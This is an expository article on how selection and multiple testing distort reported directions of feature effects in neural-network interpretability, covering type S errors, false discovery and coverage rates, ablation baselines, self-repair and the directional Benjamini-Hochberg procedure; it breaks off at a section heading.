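# Reporting the direction of feature effects in neural networks after selection

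## Why reported directions of feature effects go wrong

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Much of their work is on *features*, units inside the network whose influence on the output can be studied one at a time. A feature may be a single neuron, or a direction in the network's internal activity found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activity as a combination of thousands of candidate features, few of them active on any given text. Researchers often examine every feature and report the handful that stand out, usually with the direction of each one's effect, meaning whether it "raises" or "lowers" some behaviour of the model.

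Some reported directions of feature effects are wrong. A feature can stand out because its effect is large or because the noise in its measurement happened to be large. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals do not account for how the reported features were chosen.

### Measuring one feature

To measure a feature's effect, researchers change the feature and record how an output changes. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero or to a reference average. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raises the probability to 0.403, so on this prompt the feature was lowering the probability of "Turkish".

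Intervening on a feature matters because the correlation between its activity and the output can have the opposite sign from its effect. Guo and colleagues found that, for ablations with a nonzero effect, a linear regression on the feature's activity predicted the right sign in only 17–35% of cases, while the model's gradients did so in 91–97%. Correcting for selection does not fix this kind of error. The rest of this section assumes that the researcher has measured the intended effect and that the only source of error is sampling noise.

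A claim about a feature's general effect needs evidence from more than one prompt. Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on 400 prompts, and the log-probability of the right answer rises by 0.020 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompts. Another 400 prompts would give a somewhat different average, and the standard error measures how much such averages vary. For independently drawn prompts, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, here 0.20/20 = 0.010. The z-score is the average divided by its standard error, here 0.020/0.010 = 2.0.

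Y is this estimate divided by its standard error, and θ is the true effect, averaged over the whole population of prompts, divided by the same standard error. With several hundred prompts, Y is usually approximately normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1.

The two-sided p-value is the probability that a feature with θ = 0 would give an estimate at least this far from zero in either direction. For Y = 2.0 it is about 0.046. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from Y − 1.96 to Y + 1.96, here from 0.04 to 3.96. It excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05. Here it does, so the researcher concludes that ablation raises the output. This interval is *marginal*, meaning that its guarantee holds for one feature, fixed before anyone saw the data. Over repeated experiments on that feature, 95% of the intervals contain θ. If θ is not zero, the chance of reporting the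 wrong sign is at most 2.5%.

### What selection does to the guarantee

Now suppose the researcher examines many features and reports only those with Y above 1.96 or below −1.96. If a feature's true effect is positive but small, say θ = 0.3, then Y = 0.3 + Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The feature is reported with the correct sign with probability P(Z > 1.66) = 0.0485, and with the wrong sign with probability P(Z < −2.26) = 0.0119. The total is 0.0604, so about 6% of such features are reported, and about one in five of those (0.0119/0.0604) has the wrong sign.

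The 95% intervals do worse. An interval misses θ when Y is above 2.26 or below −1.66. Estimates above 2.26 occur with probability 0.025, and all of them pass the threshold. Every feature that passes on the negative side also has an interval that misses θ, which adds 0.0119. About 61% of reported features (0.0369/0.0604) therefore have intervals that miss θ.

In a network with 10,000 features, each with a true effect of +0.3, about 604 would pass on average. Of these, 119 would have the wrong sign, and another 250 would have the right sign but an interval entirely above the true effect. The marginal guarantee still holds for the whole collection, since about 9,500 of the 10,000 intervals contain θ, but 9,265 of those belong to unreported features.

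*Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings* (Owen, 2016) works through nearly the same case, with the power, the probability of passing the threshold, fixed at 6%. This corresponds to a true effect of about 0.295 standard errors. About 20% of the significant results had the wrong sign, and the significant results exaggerated the size of the effect eightfold on average. Even the smallest significant estimate was 6.65 times the size of the true effect.

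How bad the problem is depends on the true effect, as the same calculation shows for other values of θ:

| True effect θ, in standard errors | Features that pass ±1.96 | Wrong sign among those that pass | "95%" intervals that miss among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | neither sign is right | 100% |
| 0.3 | 6.0% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 17.0% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 51.6% | below 0.01% | 4.9% |
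| 3 | 85.1% | below 0.001% | 2.9% |

Sign errors quickly become rarer as effects grow. Owen considers them negligible once power reaches about 30%, while at 50% power significant estimates still exaggerate the effect by a factor of about 1.4. But a screen of thousands of features is likely to include many with weak effects, and these can outnumber the strong ones among those that pass. If 9,900 features have effects of 0.3 standard errors and 100 have effects of 3, about 683 pass, only 85 of them from the strong group. About 17% of the reported directions are wrong, and 54% of the intervals miss the true effect.

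Ranking features by the raw size of their estimates adds another bias, towards the features measured least precisely. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) illustrates this by comparing estimators with standard deviations of 1 and 3. When the true effect is zero, the noisier estimate is more than 3 units from zero about 32% of the time, and the other about 0.3% of the time.

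Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, prove that the ordinary 95% interval keeps its coverage after selection of the larger of two estimates if their errors are symmetric and exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This guarantee does not extend to the largest of three or more estimates. If all true effects are zero and the estimates are independent, the interval around the largest of ten covers the true effect 78% of the time, and the interval around the largest of a hundred covers it only 8% of the time.

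### Wrong signs as an error of their own

Statisticians call a confident statement with the wrong sign a type S error, and an exaggerated magnitude a type M error. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin recommend estimating both when designing a study. The idea goes back to a 2000 paper in which Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx asked how often researchers' "claims with confidence" about a direction are wrong. A 2016 post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, connects such errors to flat priors. Treating a 95% interval that excludes zero as strong evidence of the sign amounts to assuming beforehand that huge effects are as plausible as tiny ones, which is a bad assumption for a network where most effects are tiny.

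The usual null hypothesis, that ablating a feature leaves the average output exactly unchanged, is rarely true if the feature fires on at least some of the prompts. (If it never fires on them, setting it to zero changes nothing.) Barber and Candès (2016), in *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference*, quote John Tukey's remark that the effects of any two things always differ "in some decimal place", so the sensible question is which way they differ. A researcher who counts a reported feature as an error only when its true effect is zero may therefore find almost no errors. In the network of 10,000 features with effects of 0.3, no reported feature has a zero effect, yet a fifth of the reported directions are wrong.

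*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that testing against a minimum effect, the smallest one worth caring about, is more coherent and practical than computing type S errors. This argument is reasonable for a single planned test, because the chance of a sign error is never above 2.5% and a minimum-effect test also screens out trivial findings. But in a screen of 10,000 features, 2.5% can amount to 250 wrong directions, all of which end up in the short list that people read. Minimum-effect tests also need a correction for selection.

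### Four error rates

Suppose the researcher examines m features and reports R of them, where R depends on the data. Each rate below is the expected value, written E, of a proportion of errors among the reported features.

- False discovery rate: FDR = E[ V₀ / max(R, 1) ], where V₀ is the number of reported features with θ = 0.
- Mixed directional FDR = E[ V_M / max(R, 1) ], where V_M is the number of reported features whose stated sign, positive or negative, differs from the sign of θ. A zero effect has neither sign, so any stated direction counts as wrong.
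- Weak directional FDR = E[ V_W / max(R, 1) ], where each statement is either "positive" or "zero or negative" and V_W is the number of false ones.
- False coverage rate: FCR = E[ V_C / max(R, 1) ], where V_C is the number of reported intervals that do not contain θ.

When the researcher reports nothing, there are no errors, and the term max(R, 1) makes the proportion 0/1 = 0. Barber and Candès use this form for the FDR and the mixed rate. *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control* (Weinstein and Yekutieli, 2014) uses it for the weak rate and the FCR. *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2005) introduced the FCR.

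This convention explains why the FCR stays below 5% with one feature but not with many. For m independent features that all have θ = 0.3, the FCR of ordinary 95% intervals is 61% multiplied by the probability that at least one feature passes. With one feature, that probability is 6.0% and the FCR is 3.7%. The FCR rises to 28% with ten features and 61% with a hundred. The corresponding directional error rates are 1.2%, 9% and 20%. Weinstein and Yekutieli give a general result for a single feature. Reporting a marginal interval only when it determines the sign keeps the FCR at or below the nominal level, because a wrong interval is no more likely to be reported than to be computed.

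The mixed directional FDR is at least as large as the FDR, because it counts every reported zero effect as an error and also every nonzero effect reported with the wrong sign. It is also at least as large as the weak rate, if the weak rate treats each claim of "negative" as "zero or negative". That change makes claims that call a zero effect negative correct and leaves the status of all other claims the same. The weak rate can therefore be lower than the FDR, which still counts those claims as errors.

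Intervals and directions are connected through *sign-determining* intervals, which contain only positive values, or only zero and negative values. Suppose a researcher reports such an interval for every selected feature and reads the direction from it. If the interval contains only positive values, the stated direction is "positive", and it is wrong only when θ ≤ 0. Then θ lies outside the interval. If the interval contains only zero and negative values, the statement is wrong only when θ > 0, and again θ lies outside. So every wrong direction is also a missed coverage, V_W ≤ V_C in every data set, and dividing by the same max(R, 1) and taking expectations gives

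weak directional FDR ≤ FCR.

The argument needs no independence and no normal distribution. If the intervals always leave out zero, it covers the mixed rate as well.

An interval can miss the true effect even when the reported direction is right. For example, if θ = 0.3 and Y = 2.5, the interval from 0.54 to 4.46 has the right sign but does not contain θ. This happened for 250 of the 604 reported features above, which is why 61% of the intervals were wrong but only 20% of the directions. The two error rates are equal when the researcher reports only the whole positive or the whole non-positive half-line as the interval, because such an interval gives no information beyond the direction. A bound on the share of wrong directions therefore does not show that the accompanying intervals are reliable.

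### An average over the findings, or no errors at all

Controlling any of the four rates still allows some errors. A stricter goal is a small probability that *any* reported direction or interval is wrong. The simplest way to achieve this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of features. For 10,000 features and a level of 5%, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.56 standard errors. A feature with a true effect of 3 standard errors then passes about 6% of the time, down from 85%.

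Guarding against even one wrong direction is usually too strict for a screen. A screen produces a list of candidates for further work, and a list of 200 directions with ten wrong ones is still useful if readers know to expect about ten. Rules that control the average proportion of wrong directions can also use a more lenient threshold when many features stand out, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does when it chooses a cutoff for p-values.

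The FCR is an average over the whole reported list, and Benjamini and colleagues warn that controlling it for the list does not control it for subsets. In their example, a drug screen yields ten promising molecules, of which one or two go on to further experiments. The same problem arises in interpretability when a paper reports 200 features and its abstract discusses three. For such cases, Benjamini and colleagues propose controlling the probability that any interval on the reported list misses the true effect. This is less demanding than protecting all m features at once, and readers can select further from the list without changing the intervals. It is the better target if one wrong direction would do serious damage, for instance because engineers mean to steer a deployed model with that feature. For the screen itself, the average seems the right target, as long as nobody quotes the rate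 for a hand-picked few.

### How far interpretability has adopted such rates

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems in that field, note that sparse autoencoders have produced tens of millions of candidate features. They observe that many current findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative assessment, which raises concerns about cherry-picking, and suggest that statisticians could develop multiple-testing frameworks for screening thousands of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also criticises the use of carefully selected examples, and adds that many papers omit comparisons with simple baselines such as random activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the search for circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour,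 as an estimation problem, and notes that results seldom come with uncertainty estimates.

Some papers do correct for multiple comparisons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers an autoencoder with 32,000 features and controls the FDR with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that serve as controls. Without correction, a 5% threshold would let through 1,600 of the 32,000 features even if none had any effect. Guo and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each task when selecting features, and they measure the effects on 1,755 prompts kept apart from the 7,063 used for selection. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the same procedure to 18 tests, one for each combination of six models and three kinds of intervention, and 14 stay below 0.05. This correction covers the summary tests of the paper's main claim but not the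 choice of components inside each model, which involves far more comparisons.

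## Fixing the effect and the list of features in advance

Whether a stated direction is correct depends on how the effect is defined. The sentence "this feature raises the probability of a refusal" does not specify how the researcher altered the feature, what value replaced its activation, which output counted as a refusal, or which prompts the average covers. Each combination of these choices defines a different θ, and two of these θs can have opposite signs. A researcher who chooses the combination after seeing the results introduces selection that the number of features, m, does not reflect.

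### Choices that can reverse the sign

Suppose a feature with activation a adds 4a − a² to the right answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. This term rises until a = 2 and then falls. On the prompts of interest, a = 3, so the term equals 3.

| Intervention | New activation | Change in the logit | The feature appears to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 | raise the logit |
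| Mean ablation, if the reference average is 2 | 2 | +1 | lower the logit |
| Steering, adding 1 | 4 | −3 | lower the logit |
| Gradient at the current activation | just above 3 | −2 per unit | lower the logit |

The direction of the effect also depends on the output measured. If the feature also adds 2a to the logit of a rival answer, zero ablation at a = 3 lowers the right answer's logit by 3 and the rival's by 6. The feature then raises the right answer's logit but reduces its lead over the rival. The population of prompts matters too. On prompts where a = 1, steering by one unit raises the right answer's logit from 3 to 4 instead of lowering it.

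Each of these answers is correct, but for a different question. Zero ablation compares the model with one that lacks the feature, while steering shows what happens when an engineer increases the feature's activation. Gradient attribution multiplies the slope at the current activation by the distance to a baseline. It approximates ablation, takes little compute, and works well where the response is nearly linear.

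Even with a straight-line response, the same baseline can have different effects on different prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablations on a common scale, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. If v is the value that replaces the activation, a₀ the midpoint between the pair's two activations, and Δ the partner's activation minus the prompt's own, the dose is λ = 2(a₀ − v)/Δ. The unaltered model has λ = 1, and swapping in the partner's activation gives λ = −1. Suppose a feature has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation then gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the true-false signal and doubles its size, and λ = +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it.

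The baseline does not always change the conclusion. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that map an item to the next in a sequence, tested this. For successorship, it reports 33% with direct effects and resampled activations, 27% with total effects and average activations, and 30% with total effects and resampled activations. The other three behaviours stayed between 6% and 11% throughout.

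Some smaller choices also need to be on record:

- Setting a feature to a fixed value ("clamping") lowers its activation on some prompts and raises it on others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added a fixed amount instead, to avoid the sign flips this causes.
- A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activity imperfectly. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore compared the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction, not with the original activity. Otherwise the measured effect would include the reconstruction error.
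- Ablation effects have the opposite sign to the feature's contribution, so a paper has to state which of the two its signs describe. Hoang and colleagues report the effect of removal.

Some outputs can move in only one direction. In one experiment, Hoang and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts that the model had answered correctly. This accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, so no feature could appear to hurt performance. Removing random sets of similarly active features lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points on average, so the experiment needed such sets as a comparison.

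### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose that ablating a feature raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.30 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.40 on the other 40%. The average change is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.40 = +0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.34 across prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0034 and the z-score is 5.8. The average is practically certain to be positive, even though ablation lowers the log-probability on 4,000 of the prompts. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, the average would be −0.05.

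Hoang and colleagues looked for such features with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and three types of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. For each selected feature, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active, removed the feature, and recorded the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary as one vector per prompt. The average cosine similarity between these vectors is 1 if they all point the same way. It is near zero if they are unrelated, or if half point one way and half the opposite way.

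A feature counted as having one direction if the average similarity reached 0.80. It counted as split in sign if the vectors lay close to a single line, with at least 15% of the prompts on each side. The largest group of features came from a task about which country a city is in, and 10,632 of these had enough usable prompts. Only 25 of the 10,632 had one direction, and 14 were split in sign. Of another 239 features, from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule, three had one direction and none was split in sign.

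These numbers are less worrying for a researcher who has chosen a single output, because the vectors cover every token in the vocabulary, and a feature can raise one particular token on every prompt while its effects on the others vary. They are still evidence against unqualified statements about what a feature "does". Among the 39 features whose effects fell clearly into one of the two single-line patterns, more than a third pushed in opposite directions on different prompts. The features all came from one layer of one small model, and the researchers had selected them for particular tasks.

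Duan measured the steering effects of 300 features in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts for each feature were 48-token Wikipedia passages, including some that activated it strongly, some chosen at random, and some that activated it barely or not at all. Duan added the feature's direction at the last token and compared each passage's vector of logit changes with the feature's average vector. "Signed stability" is the mean cosine similarity between them. "Absolute stability" ignores the sign of each cosine, so a gap between the two scores means that some effects point against the average.

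Duan also tested groups of 25 to 32 of the features on fresh passages, choosing some for predicted clean steering and others for predicted side effects. Absolute stability was 0.61 in the clean group and 0.54 in the other in GPT-2-small, and 0.88 and 0.80 in Pythia-70M. In both models, signed stability matched absolute stability to three decimals, so almost no effects opposed the average. In Gemma-2-2B, absolute stability was only 0.17 to 0.21 and signed stability 0.07 to 0.10. The figures for its random control group (0.201 and 0.071) imply that opposing effects had nearly half the weight of agreeing ones. Absolute stability was also low in Llama-3.1-8B, at about 0.22 and 0.21. Effects therefore look far more stable in the two smallest models than in the two larger ones, although each model had a different autoencoder, which may explain part of the gap.

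For a single chosen output, the clearest evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers compute from contrasting examples instead of taking them from an autoencoder. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had a positive effect on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual samples.

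Researchers can observe this kind of variation directly. If the output is a logit, they can measure the effect on a given prompt without sampling noise by running the model with and without the intervention and subtracting. They can then count the prompts on which the output rises and report that share next to the average. If "raises" means "raises on most prompts", θ can be the share of prompts on which the output rises minus the share on which it falls. If researchers expect opposite effects in two groups, such as questions and statements, each group can have its own θ, which doubles m.

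### One feature alone, or given the others

Ablating one feature measures its effect while the rest of the model is unaltered. This can differ from its effect once other features have changed. For example, if either of two features is enough to produce an answer, the model loses the answer only when both are removed. A screen that ablates one feature at a time therefore measures an effect of zero for each, even though both contribute.

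Other components can also compensate for an ablated one. A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the final logit without passing through later components. Its *total effect* also includes what later components do in response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit after an ablation minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) instead measures compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers.

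With self-repair of 1.1 in this example, the logit would rise by 0.1 after the ablation. A head that writes in favour of the right answer would then appear to suppress it. *Explorations of Self-Repair* found repair on ordinary pretraining text to be incomplete and noisy, so such reversals are probably uncommon on average, but a weak component or a small set of prompts could still show one.

Ahmad and colleagues documented sign changes in the components that do the compensating. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They altered the core neurons by different doses and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. For doses from −1 to 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

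contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the component's connection to the core. A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the unaltered model, where λ = 1. When the dose removes the core's signal (λ = 0), the same component contributes +1. Of the 81 later components examined, 52 had a reliably negative γ and 16 had a reliably positive one. One Gemma neuron went from −2.1 to +3.9 in logit units as the dose moved away from the unaltered model, although the doses in that experiment reached −7, far outside the core neurons' natural range.

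Such a neuron opposes the right verdict in the intact model but supports it when the model's core neurons are disabled. An engineer who plans to change several features at once needs to know the neuron's effect when other features are also changed, which single ablations do not measure.

A joint ablation can test a whole group of features. Hoang and colleagues removed nine features together on a task where the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. They note that this does not show that each of the nine is necessary. Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ablated groups of features that tend to be active together and found that the model's outputs changed in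 predictable ways. For such groups, reporting one direction of effect for the group may be more useful than reporting one for each member.

A screen can hardly cover every combination, since 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs. It is usually more practical to measure the effect of altering each feature alone, and to say "alone" in the claim. A feature may still contribute even if altering it alone has almost no effect. Tests of conditional association, such as knockoffs, are needed for the separate question of whether a feature's activity adds information about an outcome beyond what the other features provide.

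### What counts as one observation

The standard error depends on what the researcher treats as an independent observation. For an intervention, the natural first choice is the difference between two runs on the same prompt, one with the intervention and one without. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer has a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts, both with and without the ablation, and the two values have a correlation of 0.995. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 2.0 × √(2 × 0.005) = 0.20, so with 400 prompts the standard error is 0.010. Comparing 400 ablated prompts with 400 different unablated ones would give a standard error of 0.14, which is too large to detect an average change of 0.020.

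If the 400 prompts are 20 templates with 20 names filled into each, they are not independent, because effects within a template are probably correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The standard error rises from 0.010 to 0.026, and the z-score for an average of 0.020 falls from 2.0 to 0.8. The simplest remedy is to average within each template and treat the 20 averages as the data. The cutoff for a two-sided 5% test is then 2.09 instead of 1.96, because the spread is estimated from only 20 values.

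This matters for large generated datasets. For each of four tasks, Hoang and colleagues built 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families, with 50 queries each. At the same correlation of 0.3, these examples would give about as much information as 3,200 independent prompts. If the claim concerns only those 1,000 families, variation between families is not sampling error, and 50,000 is the appropriate number. But most readers will assume the claim extends to new prompts of the same kind.

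When the output is sampled text, the researcher should average the samples for each prompt and treat the average as one observation, because extra samples reduce the noise for that prompt but don't add prompts. A claim about models trained from different seeds needs several trained models, and each model counts as one observation however many prompts it answers. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random initializations can also learn substantially different features, so a claim about a numbered feature applies only to the autoencoder it came from.

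In many screens, features that are active on only a few prompts have skewed estimates, and using the same prompts for all features makes their errors correlated. Averaging over all prompts instead of only those where the feature is active changes the size of an ablation effect but not its sign, because the effect is zero wherever the feature is inactive.

### Unstable estimates in circuit discovery

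*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much such estimates vary. It studied edges, the connections between a model's components, on three standard tasks in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Exact effects were feasible to compute only in GPT-2-small, where the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For a popular gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

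If an effect is normally distributed across prompts, about 2% of prompts have the opposite sign from the mean when the standard deviation is half the mean, and 16% do when the two are equal. The sign of the mean is easy to establish in both cases, since 100 independent prompts would give z-scores of 20 and 10. Problems come from weak effects, where the mean is a small fraction of the standard deviation, and from the rules that decide which edges to report.

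To test those rules, the researchers drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts and repeated the whole search for each. They compared the resulting circuits by overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.56 with resampling, 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, and 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind. Changing the method could lower the overlap further. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.09.

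An edge near the cutoff can drop out of a circuit without its effect changing direction, so low overlap does not mean that signs were unstable. The study did not count sign changes, but it shows that a standard error computed for one fixed method omits a large source of disagreement. The researchers recommend reporting the overlap between resampled circuits, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and varying the intervention to see whether the result holds. The equivalent for directions would be to report how many of the stated signs stay the same under a second baseline.

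### Fixing the list

The number m has to count every effect the researcher could have reported, not only those in the final table. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, use "universe" to mean all the hypotheses that could have been selected if the data had been different.

A filter that uses the outcome data does not reduce m, the number of features the correction must account for. Suppose none of 10,000 features has an effect, and the researcher first discards those with p-values above 0.1. About 1,000 remain. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the number of features with p-values below a cutoff t with the number expected there by chance, m × t. The expected number is still 10,000t, since the filter removed only features with large p-values. A researcher who uses m = 1,000 underestimates it tenfold, so a nominal error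 level of 5% is effectively 50%. The remedy is to keep m = 10,000 or to divide the surviving p-values by 0.1, as Goeman and Solari do in a small example with two hypotheses.

A filter is harmless if it carries no information about the errors in the estimates. The surviving estimates then behave as if the researcher had examined only those features, so m can be the number of features that survive. Filters based on the model's weights meet this condition. Ahmad and colleagues listed components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, fixed the list before altering anything, and controlled the FDR across the full list for each model. Khan, Channawar and colleagues, in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the geometry of an autoencoder's weights partly predicts how strongly a feature must be steered to produce a given effect, so a researcher could use it to drop unpromising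 features. Duan excluded features that were almost never or almost always active. Such a filter is safest when the researcher measures activity on text that isn't used to estimate the effects.

Another option is to choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Guo and colleagues did. Goeman and Solari prove that for any method that selects first and then tests with the remaining information, some method applied to the full set of features finds at least as much. Splitting a fixed dataset can therefore waste information. In interpretability this loss is often small, because new prompts are easy to obtain and most of the computing time goes to ablating thousands of features. Screening features with a fast gradient method on one set of prompts, then running exact ablations of the selected features on new prompts, is a sensible use of that time.

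Trying several layers, metrics or steering strengths increases m. With 10,000 features, three metrics and four strengths, there are 120,000 effects that could be reported. For a feature with no effect, the chance that at least one of 12 independent estimates falls outside ±1.96 is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Estimates from the same prompts are correlated, which usually lowers this chance, but not to 5%. The researcher can count all 120,000 effects in m, or choose the metric and strength using separate prompts. A second metric does not add to m if it serves only as a check and could never have replaced the main one.

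The number of comparisons included in a correction can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Duan made 18 comparisons between features predicted to steer cleanly and features predicted to have side effects, and designated 8 of these comparisons in advance as the main ones. One comparison, about side effects in GPT-2-small, had a p-value of 0.020. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, it was 0.032 among the 8 main comparisons and 0.059 among all 18. Duan reports both corrected values, so readers can see that the result's significance depends on the advance designation.

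Writing the plan down beforehand also protects results that go against expectation. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) fixed the design, the minimum effect worth reporting and the rules for a verdict before looking at measurements of a geometric property of active features in Gemma 2 2B. The result was the opposite of the prediction, and Richards reported it that way. Without a plan, it would have been easy to redefine the measure until the sign came out as expected.

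### Showing part of a valid list

Benjamini and colleagues' warning about subsets of a reported list applies to directions as well as to intervals. Suppose a procedure yields 100 directions, of which 10 are wrong, as expected at an error level of 10%. If the paper shows ten of them at random, about one will be wrong. But papers tend to show the most striking ones, and the error rate among those may not be 10%.

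Findings are often striking because they contradict what the feature seems to represent, such as a "politeness" feature that makes insults more likely. Suppose 85 of the 90 correct directions fit the feature's apparent meaning and 5 contradict it. The 10 wrong directions are mostly noise, so perhaps 5 fit and 5 contradict it. That makes ten surprising findings. If the paper shows these ten under the heading "FDR controlled at 10%", the heading is true of the full list, but the error rate among the examples is 50%. In the worst case, all ten examples could be wrong.

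Choosing the findings with the largest z-scores is less harmful. It usually lowers the share of wrong signs, because a large z-score in the wrong direction is rare. However, the stated guarantee does not cover the selection, and the estimated effect sizes are still exaggerated.

The researcher can publish the full list and state that the error rate applies to the whole list. If the surprising findings matter most, the researcher can define them in advance, for instance as effects that contradict the feature's label, and run the procedure on those claims alone. The researcher can also retest the ten chosen features on new prompts. For ten features, even a Bonferroni correction at 5% needs a threshold of 2.81 standard errors, compared with 4.56 for the original 10,000.

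## Reporting the direction alone

The simplest valid report states a direction for each selected feature and gives no interval. The standard way to produce one is the directional BH procedure, which Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed in the 2005 paper that introduced the FCR. It runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and attaches a sign to each finding:

1. Compute the two-sided p-value of each of the m estimates.
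2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find R, the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rq/m. If there is no such r, report nothing.
4. Report the R features with the smallest p-values, each as "positive" if its estimate is above zero and "negative" if it is below.

As an example, take ten features with q = 0.10 and the following estimates, in standard errors:

| r | Estimate Y | Two-sided p-value | Cutoff at level q (rq/m) | Cutoff at level 2q (2rq/m) |
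|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −3.2 | 0.0014 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.0093 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.028 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −1.9 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 0.080 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 0.134 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.617 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.841 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At level q, the fourth p-value is below its cutoff and every later one is above its own. The procedure therefore reports four directions: positive for 4.1, 2.6 and 2.2, and negative for −3.2. At level 2q it would report seven.

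### Why the procedure limits wrong signs

Suppose the estimates are independent. For each feature i, let rᵢ be the number of features the procedure would report if feature i had a p-value of 0. This number depends only on the other features. The procedure reports feature i exactly when its p-value is at most rᵢq/m, and it then reports rᵢ features in total. For the estimate −1.9 in the example, rᵢ = 5 and the threshold is 0.05, so the procedure does not report the feature, whose p-value is 0.057.

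A wrong direction for feature i adds 1/rᵢ to the proportion of errors. How likely that is depends on the true effect:

- If θ = 0, either direction is wrong. The p-value falls below rᵢq/m with probability rᵢq/m, so the expected contribution is (rᵢq/m)/rᵢ = q/m.
- If θ > 0, only an estimate far below zero gives a wrong direction. With no effect, this would happen with probability rᵢq/(2m), and a positive effect makes it rarer. The expected contribution is at most q/(2m). The same holds for θ < 0, with the signs reversed.

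If m₀ of the m features have an effect of exactly zero, adding up the contributions gives

mixed directional FDR ≤ (q/2)(1 + m₀/m).

The bound is q when every effect is zero and q/2 when no effect is zero. With q = 0.10 and 40% of the effects equal to zero, the bound is 0.07. The actual rate is close to q/2 if all the effects are nonzero but tiny, and far lower if most are large.

The argument holds for any known error distribution that is symmetric around zero, not just the normal distribution, as long as an effect never makes large estimates of the opposite sign more likely. The estimates must also be independent, which they usually are not when the features are measured on the same prompts.

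### Weak statements and level 2q

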